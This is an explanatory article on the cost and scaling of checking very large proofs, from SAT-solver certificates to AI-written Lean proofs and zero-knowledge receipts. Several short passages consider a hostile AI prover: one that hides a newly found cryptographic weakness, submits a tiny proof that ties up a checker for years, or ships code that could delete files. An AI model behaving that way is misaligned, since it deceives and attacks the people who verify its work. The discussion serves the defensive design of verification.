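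A computer can check in a second that a division of the first 7,824 positive integers into two parts puts no Pythagorean triple entirely in one part. Proving that no such division exists for the first 7,825 required a formula with one variable per number, and the variable is true if the number goes in the first part. Each triple contributes two clauses, which prevent its three numbers from all going in the first part or all going in the second.

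```
a or b or c                  (not all three in the second part)
not a or not b or not c      (not all three in the first part)
```

The team removed constraints that could not affect the answer, which left 14,672 clauses. They also assigned the number 2,520 to one part, since the parts are interchangeable.

The team divided the problem into a million cases, then split those into billions of smaller ones. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores, with 21,900 CPU hours spent choosing the splits and 13,200 solving the resulting cases. Tuning the rules for choosing splits greatly reduced the total, which the team had earlier estimated at about 300,000 hours.

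The proof took up almost 200 terabytes in the DRAT format, and DRAT-trim checked it in about 16,000 CPU hours. Compression brought it down to 14 terabytes, which was still too much to share, so the team published a 68-gigabyte list of the cases instead. Anyone can use the list to regenerate the proof, which takes another 13,000 CPU hours, and then check it.

The one readable fact the computation produced is that every valid division of the first 7,824 numbers puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one part and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't go in either part. This explains why no valid division includes 7,825, but nobody has a short argument for why every valid division of the first 7,824 numbers must place the pairs this way.

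DRAT-trim is an ordinary C program that could have bugs, so *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* repeated the check with a program proven sound in Rocq. Regenerating the proof took 508 CPU days, adding hints took 871 and checking the result took 2,608. The hints increased the proof from 175 to 389 terabytes. The paper's format couldn't express the step that fixes 2,520 in one part. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later checked that remaining piece using the LRAT format, which can express the step. The check took under nine seconds with a checker verified in ACL2, another proof assistant.

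### Schur number five

*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) describes a proof about ten times as large. The task is to colour the numbers from 1 to *n* so that no *a*, *b* and *c* of the same colour satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*, where *a* and *b* may be equal. With two colours, the largest possible *n* is 4. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, so 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 can't be red because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue because 2 + 3 = 5.

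With five colours the limit is 160. A solver can find a colouring of 160 numbers in less than a minute, but ruling out a colouring of 161 required solving 10,330,615 cases, which took just over 14 CPU years. The work took under three days because 2,400 copies of the solver ran at once.

The solver's DRAT proof was 0.88 petabytes after compression. Converting it to LRAT with DRAT-trim took 20.5 CPU years and produced a proof of 2.18 petabytes, also compressed. A checker verified in ACL2 then took another 15.6 CPU years to check it. The proof that the cases cover everything was only 3 gigabytes. The only unverified part was the dozen or so lines of C that write the original formula, which Heule judged simple enough to check by reading.

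### Whether checking was cheaper than solving

The table gives the costs in CPU years. The ratio divides all the work after solving by the work of solving.

| Proof and checker | Solving | Adding hints | Checking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, DRAT-trim | 4.0 | none | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Pythagorean triples, checker verified in Rocq | 4.0 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Schur number five, checker verified in ACL2 | 14 | 20.5 | 15.6 | 2.6 |

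The second row compares runs by different teams on different machines, so its ratio is rough. Still, confirming each of these results with a formally verified checker took well over twice as much computation as finding it.

The first row looks better partly because the solver spent more than 60 percent of its time choosing splits. The proof records only which splits it chose, so the checker doesn't repeat the work of choosing them. DRAT-trim took 16,000 hours, slightly more than the 13,200 hours spent on the cases themselves. For Schur number five, choosing splits took only about a fifth of the time, so the checker had less to skip.

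Heule concluded that people can now validate any solver result "with reasonable overhead". A factor of 2.6 is reasonable if the alternative is trusting a 14-year computation unchecked, but it is still far more work than checking a factorization, which takes a single multiplication.

Solvers that write their own hints have since improved the ratio. They would make most of the 20.5 years spent on adding hints unnecessary, and on Pollitt and colleagues' problems everything beyond solving took less than a third of the solving time. *SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* reports a similar result on a hard problem from 2026, the search for small number systems that obey the school rules for addition, multiplication and powers but break one further identity. The solver MallobSat ruled out systems of up to 11 elements, and checking its hinted certificate took less time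 and memory than solving. That wasn't true of the DRAT certificates from a second solver.

### Certificates in competitions

The SAT Competition has required certificates in its tracks for unsatisfiable problems since 2013. In 2014 a few proofs exceeded 100 gigabytes, the limit on local storage. In 2025 the organisers gave each solver 5,000 seconds per problem and the checking tools 45,000, nine times as long. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* keeps the 5,000-second solver limit for 2026 and requires certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers in the main track. If the checker finds an error in a proof, the organisers disqualify the solver.

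The 2026 competition also has separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, under the same rules. The organisers can therefore know whether an AI-written solver's answers in the main track are right without understanding the solver.

Several of the accepted checkers have themselves been proved sound, including cake_lpr for LRAT and GRAT for a similar format. These verified checkers used to be slow or need a lot of memory. Pollitt and colleagues found that cake_lpr needed about as much memory as the size of the proof file, which rules it out for a terabyte proof that hasn't been split. A newer checker, verified in the proof assistant Isabelle, reads the proof as the solver writes it and, according to its developers, runs as fast as the unverified Lrat-Trim. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* uses AI agents to build the verified checkers.

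Another way to deal with huge proofs is to avoid storing them. *TACAS'26* (2026), a news page from the research group SAtRes, announces a method that checks every step while many solvers work together on related problems. In tests on up to 1,216 cores, checking added less than 33 percent to the running time on average. However, someone who receives the answer later has no proof file to check, so they have to trust the people who ran the checker or repeat the whole computation.

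### Solvers that count and calculate

Checking is much less mature for solvers that handle more than plain clauses. The steps of a *pseudo-Boolean* proof can work directly with counts, such as "at least three of these ten are true", which take many clauses to express. VeriPB rewrites such a proof in a more restricted form, and CakePB, a formally verified program, checks the result.

One use of these certificates is in MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible when no solution satisfies them all. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that writing the proof made a solver 19 percent slower in the median case, but more than 4.6 times slower on a tenth of the problems. Checking the proof took 43 times as long as solving in the median case, which the team considered too slow for practical use. They hadn't tried to speed up the checking,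 so the figure reflects the current tools more than any limit. For problems with several goals at once, *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) found that checking took roughly 10 to 30 times as long as solving.

SMT solvers combine the methods of SAT solvers with rules for arithmetic and other data types. Dafny and Verus depend on them, and the proofs that BCF sends to the Linux kernel come from one. They have no single agreed proof format. The 2023 SMT competition included proofs only as a non-competitive exhibition, and SMT-COMP's *proof track* explains that it set no definition of a valid proof. Checking can still be fast. On 39,299 proofs from the solver veriT, the checker Carcara took less time than the solver in about 82 percent of cases. *Lean-SMT* (2025) can check some SMT proofs inside Lean, which removes both the solver and the separate proof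 checker from the trusted base. Its developers tried it on 24,817 problems from the 2024 competition.

### What makes the proofs so long

*Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) describes a solver's certificate as "a log of the deductions" that the solver made. If the solver works through billions of cases, the log contains all of them. In the Schur computation, the solver learned 11 trillion clauses, and the LRAT proof has about 200 bytes for each one. The size of the proof therefore depends mostly on the length of the search.

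Hints and deletion make each logged step faster to check, and trimming removes unneeded steps. These techniques usually save a constant factor, such as two or three for trimming, so the proof still grows with the search. The 68-gigabyte file for the Pythagorean triples problem contains instructions for repeating most of the solving, so it isn't a shorter proof. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) tries to speed up cryptographic methods for these formats. Such methods could spare the recipient from reading the log, but the solver would still have to do the search.

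A proof gets much shorter only when the prover finds an argument that covers many cases at once. An AI system that passes a hard question to a SAT solver will return a certificate about as long as the solver's search, but one that discovers the right lemma might return a page. Some formulas, however, have no short proof of a given kind. Heule and colleagues asked whether their theorem has a proof people could read or whether their gigantic list of cases "is the best there is".

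## Checking AI-written proofs of millions of lines

In 2026, AI systems wrote Lean proofs of more than ten million lines, over a thousand times the length of Claude's proof for CertiCoq. These proofs contain only the arguments that a search produced, whereas a solver's certificate records the search itself. One program checked the longer of the two best-documented examples in just over three minutes, but it needed 50 gigabytes of memory and 64 threads (streams of instructions that a computer runs at the same time).

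### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, Anthropic's AI system Claude formalized a simplified version of the proof in 11 days. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the formalization contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and about 13 million lines, including some 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate. People suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem.

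Anthropic reports that the proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib and took about six billion output tokens. That is roughly 460 tokens for each line of the finished proof, far more than a line of Lean contains, so most of the tokens probably went to reasoning, reviewing and abandoned attempts.

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human proof. Wiles's proof has 129 pages, so the formal proof has about 100,000 lines of Lean per page. This ratio overstates how hard a page is to formalize, because Wiles could cite earlier theorems, while Claude had to prove the cases of them that it needed. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that the factor is also very large in theoretical computer science, and that this is why so few of the field's theorems have formal proofs.

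Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. It succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. The lab describes the platform as a single tree of statements linked by proofs. One agent posts a statement, another proves it by assuming several simpler statements, and other agents prove those. The platform keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so compiling a proof requires only the statements it relies on.

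When Prove2Me marked a theorem as proved, it had checked only that the theorem followed from the statements directly below it in the tree, so two theorems could in principle have relied on each other. Anthropic's team therefore recompiled all 29,511 proofs outside the platform and then built them as a single Lean project, which can't contain such a loop. A comparison tool replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel and confirmed that it proved the intended statement. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust that the team modified slightly for speed, also accepted every definition, theorem and axiom.

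Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project at Imperial College London to formalize the theorem, tried to compile the proof himself. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, he explains that he first put the code in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His machine quickly ran out of memory. He would not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

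Claude's own assessment of the proof, which Anthropic published, gives the time for a complete build on a similar machine.

```
5 h 52 min × 96 cores = 5.87 × 96 ≈ 563 core-hours
```

Some of this work is avoidable. Claude's agents proved each theorem in isolation, so about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. About 11,700 files also set their own limits on how long Lean may compute, some as high as 2,000 times the default.

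### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is a Lean library of about 17 million lines.

Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the claimed proof came with a four-page note and the source code, but no paper. According to Mint (2026), Alpöge said he was releasing the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Mathematicians had no readable proof to referee, so in the first days their confidence had to come from the proof checkers.

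*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports checks that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran on the day of the release. All 175,187 modules, the separate files that make up the library, compiled without errors. The export file is 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 gigabytes compressed.

| Checker | Input | Result on 20 November | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoda | export file | accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | not reported separately |
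| con-leche | export file | accepted all 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | about 50 GB |
| lean4lean | compiled modules, one at a time | accepted all 175,187 | not reported | not reported |
| Lean's official kernel | compiled modules, one at a time | accepted all 175,187 | not reported | not reported |
| Lean's official kernel | export file | still running | one thread | not reported separately |

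Sutherland recommends about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space for repeating the full comparison, which runs several of these checkers. Multiplying each running time by the number of threads gives the total computation.

```
nanoda:      1,662 s × 80 threads = 132,960 thread-seconds ≈ 36.9 thread-hours
con-leche:     195 s × 64 threads =  12,480 thread-seconds ≈  3.5 thread-hours
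```

These thread times are upper limits, because some threads may have been idle part of the time. Con-leche needed at most about 8.5 thread-milliseconds per declaration. Nanoda used almost eleven times as much thread time on the same file, so a better checker can matter as much as a shorter proof.

The faster program is also the one with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Breitner, who wrote it, first tried a checker that justified every step it took in a simpler logic, but he abandoned that design because the extra work, which he calls the "certification tax", made it too slow (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). A proof about the checker itself adds no work when the checker runs.

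The official kernel uses only one thread, and it hadn't finished when Sutherland last updated his page on 20 November. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the developers and users of Lean and Mathlib, reports that the kernel had accepted the export file by the next day. The kernel takes 33.7 minutes to check Mathlib's 5.9 gigabytes, so it would take about six hours on this file if its running time is proportional to file size.

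Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic supplied tools for both the proof and the checks. This would be a concern if his results were the only ones, but dozens of people compiled the library and got the same export file. The joint statement expresses "full confidence" in the proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules for awarding the million-dollar prize require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft that explains the methods. So people have checked the proof much faster than they have understood it.

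### Compiling the source and checking the export

The Fermat build took about 563 core-hours, while con-leche checked the longer Riemann proof in 3.5 thread-hours. The proofs and machines differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But compiling should take more computing time than checking, because Lean has to run every tactic, including its failed attempts.

Compiling also runs the prover's code, which is why Buzzard used a sandbox. Since version 4.35, Lean has included the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. A stricter mode also runs four other kernels, including nanoda and con-leche (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). For the Riemann proof, the Lean community ran its checkers on the export file, so any malicious code in the source could not affect them.

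The recipient still has to know which theorems the file proves. So Sutherland published a second, much smaller export file with the five main statements but not their proofs, which depends only on Mathlib. Con-leche compared the two files and confirmed that the large one proves all five statements. Anyone can repeat this comparison without building the library.

An export file also depends less on the version of Lean than source code does. When Anthropic's team moved the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, about a quarter of the proof files changed, and 19 percent needed individual repairs. Sutherland's instructions use Lean 4.36 to check a Riemann export that he built with 4.33. But the copy of con-leche included with Lean 4.36 declined the file because it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof, so Sutherland had to use a newer one.

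### Why checking scaled

To check a proof, a kernel needs only the statements of the theorems that the proof uses. For example, it can check a proof that uses `and_swap`, which turns a proof of "*p* and *q*" into a proof of "*q* and *p*", without having the proof of `and_swap` itself.

```
theorem and_swap_twice (h : p ∧ q) : p ∧ q :=
  and_swap (and_swap h)
```

The kernel uses the statement of `and_swap` to determine that the inner term, `and_swap h`, proves "*q* and *p*". It then applies the same statement again, with the letters exchanged, and gets "*p* and *q*", which matches the theorem. The kernel doesn't need to read the proof of `and_swap`, so it makes no difference whether that proof has one line or a million.

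One thread can therefore check `and_swap_twice` while another checks `and_swap`, and both theorems are proved if both checks succeed. An export file lists each declaration after the ones it uses, which rules out circular arguments. The Fermat proof averages about 440 lines per theorem, counting the smaller lemmas as theorems, so its 13 million lines can be checked in many small pieces.

If the average declaration stays about the same size, the total work grows roughly with the length of the proof. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares Lean checkers, reports how long the official kernel takes on files of very different sizes. It calculates these times from instruction counts, so they don't depend on the machine.

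| File | Size | Time | Seconds per megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's core library | 332 MB | 67 s | 0.20 |
| Cedar's access rules | 863 MB | 147 s | 0.17 |
| The con-leche checker | 669 MB | 216 s | 0.32 |
| The Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow | 1.5 GB | 672 s | 0.45 |
| Mathlib | 5.9 GB | 2,022 s | 0.34 |
| Test file `magma-list-deep-n21` | 1.2 MB | 2.7 s | 2.3 |
| Test file `magma-list-deep-n36` | 1.2 MB | 35.5 s | 30 |

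Apart from the two small test files, checking time per megabyte varies by less than a factor of three, although Mathlib is about 18 times the size of the core library. According to de Moura, con-leche checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, or 800 thread-seconds. The Riemann proof's file is 10.4 times as large and took 15.6 times as much thread time, which fits the same pattern. Some of the extra time per megabyte may come from using 64 threads, which tend to spend more time waiting for one another than eight do.

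Other Lean libraries are larger still. De Moura puts a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, a result in information theory, at over 50 million lines, and says people are proposing mathematical libraries of more than a billion. In October 2026, he warned that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to such sizes. One can estimate from the Riemann figures what would fail first in a billion-line library, assuming that it had the same density of declarations and that every cost grew in proportion.

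```
1,000 million lines / 17 million lines ≈ 59
export file:    59 × 61.6 GB ≈ 3.6 TB
memory:         59 × 50 GB   ≈ 2.9 TB
con-leche:      59 × 3.5 h   ≈ 200 thread-hours, or about 3 hours on 64 threads
official kernel: 59 × 6 h    ≈ 350 hours, or about two weeks
```

Con-leche would still be fast enough, but it would need almost three terabytes of memory, and few people have a machine with that much. De Moura wants a more compact binary format for export files, and checkers that recheck only what has changed. These look like engineering problems, since neither requires a new idea in logic.

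### Where length misleads

The `magma-list-deep-n36` file is about a five-thousandth of Mathlib's size, but the official kernel takes almost 90 times as long per megabyte to check it. A short proof can take a long time to check because it can require the kernel to do a long computation.

```
theorem no_double_square :
    ∀ a < 100, ∀ b < 100, 0 < b → a * a ≠ 2 * (b * b) := by
  decide +kernel
```

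The theorem is that, for nonzero whole numbers below 100, no square is twice another. Lean has a procedure that tests such statements by trying every case, and a general theorem that if the procedure returns "true", the statement holds. So the proof term only has to contain the claim that the procedure returns "true". To check this claim, the kernel runs the procedure on all 10,000 pairs of *a* and *b*. The option `+kernel` makes Lean leave the computation to the kernel instead of trying it first.

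Changing both limits from 100 to 10,000 adds four characters to the file and multiplies the number of pairs by 10,000. The classical proof that the square root of 2 is irrational covers all whole numbers at once in a few lines, so the work of checking it doesn't depend on the limits.

Five of the 175,187 Riemann modules contain computations of this kind that exceeded lean4lean's default step limit. The checker stopped at the limit, then accepted all five modules after Sutherland raised the limit. Stopping this way doesn't mean the checker found an error, but a recipient using the default settings would have had no result for those modules.

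Metamath's checker is guaranteed to run in time proportional to the length of the proof because Metamath proofs include every step. Lean lets the prover replace written steps with computation, which shortens the proof but removes this guarantee. In principle, an AI system could send a tiny file that makes Lean's kernel repeat a search lasting years. A recipient should therefore set a time limit and reject any proof that exceeds it. This protects the recipient's computer, and at worst it rejects a valid proof.

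How long a computation takes also depends on the checker. Nano-lean, the fastest checker in the Lean Kernel Arena's current round, handles `magma-list-deep-n36` in under half a second, 83 times faster than the official kernel. It is more than 11,000 times faster on another test, a 111-kilobyte file, but only 32 times faster on Mathlib. A recipient who rejects a proof because it takes too long to check may therefore only need a faster checker.

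A proof can also be easier to check than its length suggests. In the Fermat proof, 31 percent of the text is generated preambles that keep each file's settings fixed. Most of this text never reaches a kernel because it affects only how Lean compiles the source.

### From mathematics to software

Proofs about programs appear to take no longer to check than proofs in mathematics. The official kernel needs 0.17 seconds per megabyte for Cedar and 0.32 for con-leche, both programs with proofs about their behaviour, compared with 0.34 for Mathlib. At Cedar's ratio of about 3.4 lines of proof per line of model, a proof as long as the Riemann proof would cover about five million lines of model. If AI systems can write proofs on that scale, kernel time is unlikely to prevent people from checking them. But the ratio comes from one small project, and it could be much higher for code that nobody designed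 with proofs in mind.

Theorem statements are harder to scale. Mathlib's version of the Riemann Hypothesis takes two lines, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted the definitions behind it. A theorem about a program has to mention the program, or a model of it, and the data and systems it works with. No equivalent of Mathlib defines all of these.

In mathematics, when a shared library lacks the definitions a theorem needs, the statement alone can depend on thousands of lines of new ones. According to Xena, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have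 checked them all carefully.

Software also changes much more often than theorems do. Because of how kernels use statements, a programmer who rewrites a function but keeps its specification has to replace only that function's proof. Other proofs that rely only on the specification remain valid. If the specification changes, everything that relies on it may need new proofs. A company that updates a large program every day would therefore need the incremental checking that de Moura wants and an AI system that can repair proofs quickly.

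The memory requirement limits where people can use such proofs. A software company can check a 60-gigabyte file on a server before it releases a program, but an operating system that has to approve code as it arrives can't. The packet filters of 1996 succeeded partly because the operating system could check their proofs with 25 kilobytes of memory.

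## Checking a long proof without reading all of it

The checkers described so far read the whole certificate, which was a 61.6-gigabyte file for the Riemann proof. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists and cryptographers have found ways for a checker to do far less work. In return, the recipient accepts a tiny chance of error, and the prover usually has to do much more work. The shortest certificates also depend on unproven assumptions about what a prover can compute.

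### Questioning the prover

In an *interactive proof*, the checker sends the prover random questions and accepts only if the answers are consistent. A basic example is the sum-check protocol, which checks a claimed sum of a polynomial's values at many points. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The polynomial *f* below equals 1 when the clause "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false, so adding its values for the four combinations of *x* and *y* gives the number of solutions, which is three.

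```
f(x, y) = x + y − xy
p(x)    = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = x + 1
q(y)    = f(40, y)          = 40 − 39y
```

The prover claims that the total is 3 and sends *p*, the sum of *f* over both values of *y*. The checker confirms that *p*(0) + *p*(1) = 1 + 2 = 3. It then picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 40, and asks the prover to justify the value *p*(40) = 41. The prover sends *q*, and the checker confirms that *q*(0) + *q*(1) = 40 + 1 = 41. The checker then picks another random number, say 7, and works out *q*(7) and *f*(40, 7). Both are −233, so it accepts.

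Suppose the prover had claimed a total of 4. It would need a straight line with *p*(0) + *p*(1) = 4, so it couldn't send the correct line, *x* + 1. Two different lines meet at most once, so the false line has at most one chance in 101 of matching the correct one at the number the checker picks. If they don't match, the prover has another false value to justify, and *q* gives it at most one more chance in 101. The checker therefore catches the false claim at least 98 percent of the time, and it can get as close to 100 percent as it wants by choosing from a larger range of numbers.

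The protocol saves nothing with two variables, but with 100 variables the checker needs only 100 short polynomials and one evaluation of *f*, instead of a sum over about 10^30 combinations. Sum-check could in principle replace a SAT solver's certificate, because a formula with no solution has a total of 0. However, the prover has to add up every combination, including those a solver would skip, and no computer could do this for the Pythagorean triples formula, which has thousands of variables.

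Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that IP = PSPACE. This means that if a computation needs only a polynomial amount of memory, a polynomial-time checker can confirm its result by questioning a prover, even if the computation itself takes exponential time (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, 2023). The theorem puts no limit on the prover's computing power. Later researchers developed *doubly-efficient* interactive proofs, in which the prover's work is also manageable, for computations that take polynomial time.

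An interactive proof convinces only the person who chose the questions. Anyone who reads the exchange later can't tell whether the prover knew in advance that the checker would pick 40 and 7, so the prover has to repeat the procedure for each recipient.

### Reading a few random positions

A million-line proof may contain only one wrong step, and a checker that reads a few random lines will almost certainly miss it. A *probabilistically checkable proof* is a proof rewritten so that any error in the original shows up in almost every part of the new version.

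Polynomials can make a small difference between two lists easy to detect. For example, the lists 3, 5, 9 and 3, 5, 8 differ in one place out of three. We can draw a parabola through each list, with its numbers at positions 0, 1 and 2, and list the parabola's heights at positions 0 to 999. Two different parabolas meet at most twice, and these meet at positions 0 and 1, so the two lists of heights differ at the other 998 positions. A checker that compares them at one random position has a 99.8 percent chance of seeing a difference.

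A full construction must also let the checker test that the long list really comes from a polynomial and that the encoded proof obeys the rules of the logic. The PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s, shows that this is possible for any problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the checker can get useful evidence by reading just three randomly chosen bits. Each three-bit check catches a false proof only some of the time, so the checker repeats it. If each check had a one-half chance of catching a false proof, 40 checks would leave about one chance in a trillion of missing it, however long the proof was.

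The rewritten proof is longer than the original, and the prover has to commit to all of it before learning which positions the checker will read. Otherwise the prover could make up each bit as the checker requests it. A recipient could prevent this by storing the whole proof, but then the recipient would have to download terabytes to read 120 bits.

### A short receipt for a long check

A *succinct argument* solves the storage problem with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, designed so that nobody can find two files with the same one. The prover cuts the rewritten proof into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. This final fingerprint commits the prover to the entire proof. The prover hashes the final fingerprint to choose the random positions, so a checker doesn't have to choose them. It then sends the pieces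 at those positions, along with the fingerprints that connect each piece to the final one. For a proof of a billion pieces, each piece needs about 30 fingerprints.

Practical systems all produce a small file, or receipt, that anyone can check at any time. The receipt can show that a particular proof checker accepted a particular file, so the recipient checks the receipt instead of the proof. Many of these systems are also *zero-knowledge*, meaning the receipt reveals nothing about the proof except that it exists.

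A receipt gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argued that people could accept proofs from a hostile AI system because no amount of intelligence lets anyone prove a false statement. Receipts for false statements do exist, and the recipient has to assume that finding one takes more computation than any prover has. Some of the supporting mathematics is also conjecture. zkSecurity, which publishes research notes on these systems, reported in late 2025 that several papers had disproved the "proximity gaps" conjecture, which led people to ask whether hash-based receipts were still secure. The note sorts parameter settings into proven safe, only conjectured to be safe, and definitely unsafe. An AI system that is better at mathematics than the designers could find the next such result first and keep it secret.

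### Lean inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine

A zero-knowledge virtual machine runs an ordinary program and produces a receipt for the run. One such machine, SP1, writes each processor instruction as rows of numbers that must satisfy arithmetic constraints, such as *a* + *b* = *c* for an addition, and proves that every row satisfies them. In *microLean and macroLean*, a student project at MIT, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the Lean checker nanoda inside SP1. They exported each Lean proof to a file and hashed the file. The receipt commits to that hash, the theorem's statement and the number of declarations, and a separate key identifies the exact checker that ran.

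The team measured three tiny theorems. These are the results for the theorem that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* for all natural numbers.

| What the recipient gets | Time to make it | Size | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Lean proof | not applicable | 61 KB | 2.6 ms |
| A receipt without zero-knowledge | 2 minutes | 5.62 MB | 135 ms |
| A compressed, zero-knowledge receipt | 16 minutes | 4.05 KB | 276 ms |

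For theorems this small, the receipt is worse than the proof in almost every respect. Checking the compressed receipt takes about 100 times as long as checking the proof, and Wang and colleagues concede that the main benefit is secrecy. But the compressed receipt's size and checking time were nearly the same for all three theorems, while direct checking takes longer as proofs grow. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, nanoda needs 16 minutes to check all of Mathlib, so a receipt that takes a quarter of a second to check would save a lot of time.

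That receipt takes too long to make. The two-minute receipt took about 46,000 times as long to produce as the direct check. At the same ratio, a receipt for Mathlib would take about 1.4 years on the same hardware. This estimate is crude because it extrapolates from a check lasting a few milliseconds. The ratio could fall on longer runs and with graphics processors, which the team suggests using. The compression step uses a circuit of fixed size, so it should add roughly 15 minutes whatever the length of the proof.

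The students also wrote their own checker for a simplified version of Lean, in a programming language designed for zero-knowledge proofs. It was faster at making zero-knowledge receipts for the small theorems, but it couldn't produce one for the irrationality of the square root of 2.

Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, in *zkPi* (2024), had gone further with a checker built for the purpose. Their prover writes out every inference in the type-checking argument, and the receipt shows that each follows from earlier ones by a valid rule. Checking inferences that are already written out is easier than running the checker, which has to find them. Every receipt is 240 bytes long. On a sample of 2,000 theorems, the system handled 57.9 percent of those from Lean's standard library and 14.1 percent of those from Mathlib, taking at most about four and a half minutes to prove each one.

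More than half of the Mathlib sample failed because the machine ran out of its 64 gigabytes of memory. Unlike Lean's kernel, zkPi proved each theorem from first principles, so it had to include the proofs of everything the theorem depends on. Each inference also takes a lot of computation, because the circuit can't branch and must include the work for every possible rule. Laufer and colleagues suggest proving theorems one at a time and reusing the results. Another fifth of the sample needed quotient types, a Lean feature that zkPi doesn't support. The students' approach does, because nanoda covers all of Lean.

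*Ix*, which its developers call "zero-knowledge proof-carrying code", aims for a one-kilobyte certificate for all of Mathlib that takes under 100 milliseconds to check. The developers warn that nobody should use the software yet. In June 2026 one of them, samuelburnham, limited the project's benchmarks to light theorems such as the commutativity of addition, because a heavier one about lists of fixed length exhausted the memory of a 128-gigabyte machine (*ci*, 2026). The project's instructions now use that heavier theorem as an example of proving on a graphics processor, so that limit has probably changed.

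### When a receipt is worth making

At an overhead of 46,000, a receipt saves computing time overall only if more than 46,000 recipients would otherwise check the proof themselves. A popular operating system has far more users than that, but most software doesn't. A company that updates its program every day would also need a new receipt for each update.

Some recipients don't have enough memory to check a long proof directly. A phone or an operating-system kernel could instead check a receipt for a proof too large for it to load.

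Other producers want to keep the proof secret. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a company that sells software without publishing the source code. A safety proof would contain the program's invariants, which reveal much of its design. A receipt would let customers confirm that the program is safe without seeing the invariants.

A receipt also protects the recipient from a proof that is short but takes years to check. In *Aiur kernel* (2026), arthurpaulino left the usual limit on computation steps out of the version of Lean's kernel that Ix runs to make its receipts. A prover that submits a check that never finishes wastes its own time and gets no receipt.

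A receipt shows only that the checker accepted, so a bug in the checker can let someone produce a valid receipt for a false claim. Wang and colleagues describe how Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common form of encryption, without revealing the algorithm. The security firm Trail of Bits then exploited bugs in Google's checking code to make a valid proof that it had an even faster algorithm, although it had no such algorithm.

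The system that makes receipts needs checking too. *SP1 Lean* proves in Lean that SP1's constraints force each instruction to compute the right result, and *ArkLib* describes a Lean library of formal proofs about the underlying protocols, including sum-check. But most provers in production are Rust programs, so someone still has to show that the theorems apply to those programs.

### Models trained to prove their answers

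Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed *self-proving models* in 2024, which are trained to prove to a fixed checker that each answer is correct. For example, if a user asks for the largest whole number that divides both 1,071 and 462, the model answers 21 and gives 7 and −3 as proof.

```
1071 = 51 × 21
 462 = 22 × 21
  21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071
```

The first two lines show that 21 divides both numbers. The third line shows that any number that divides both also divides 21, so none can be larger. If the model had answered 7, which also divides both, it couldn't have found multipliers that give 7, because any sum of multiples of the two numbers is a multiple of 21.

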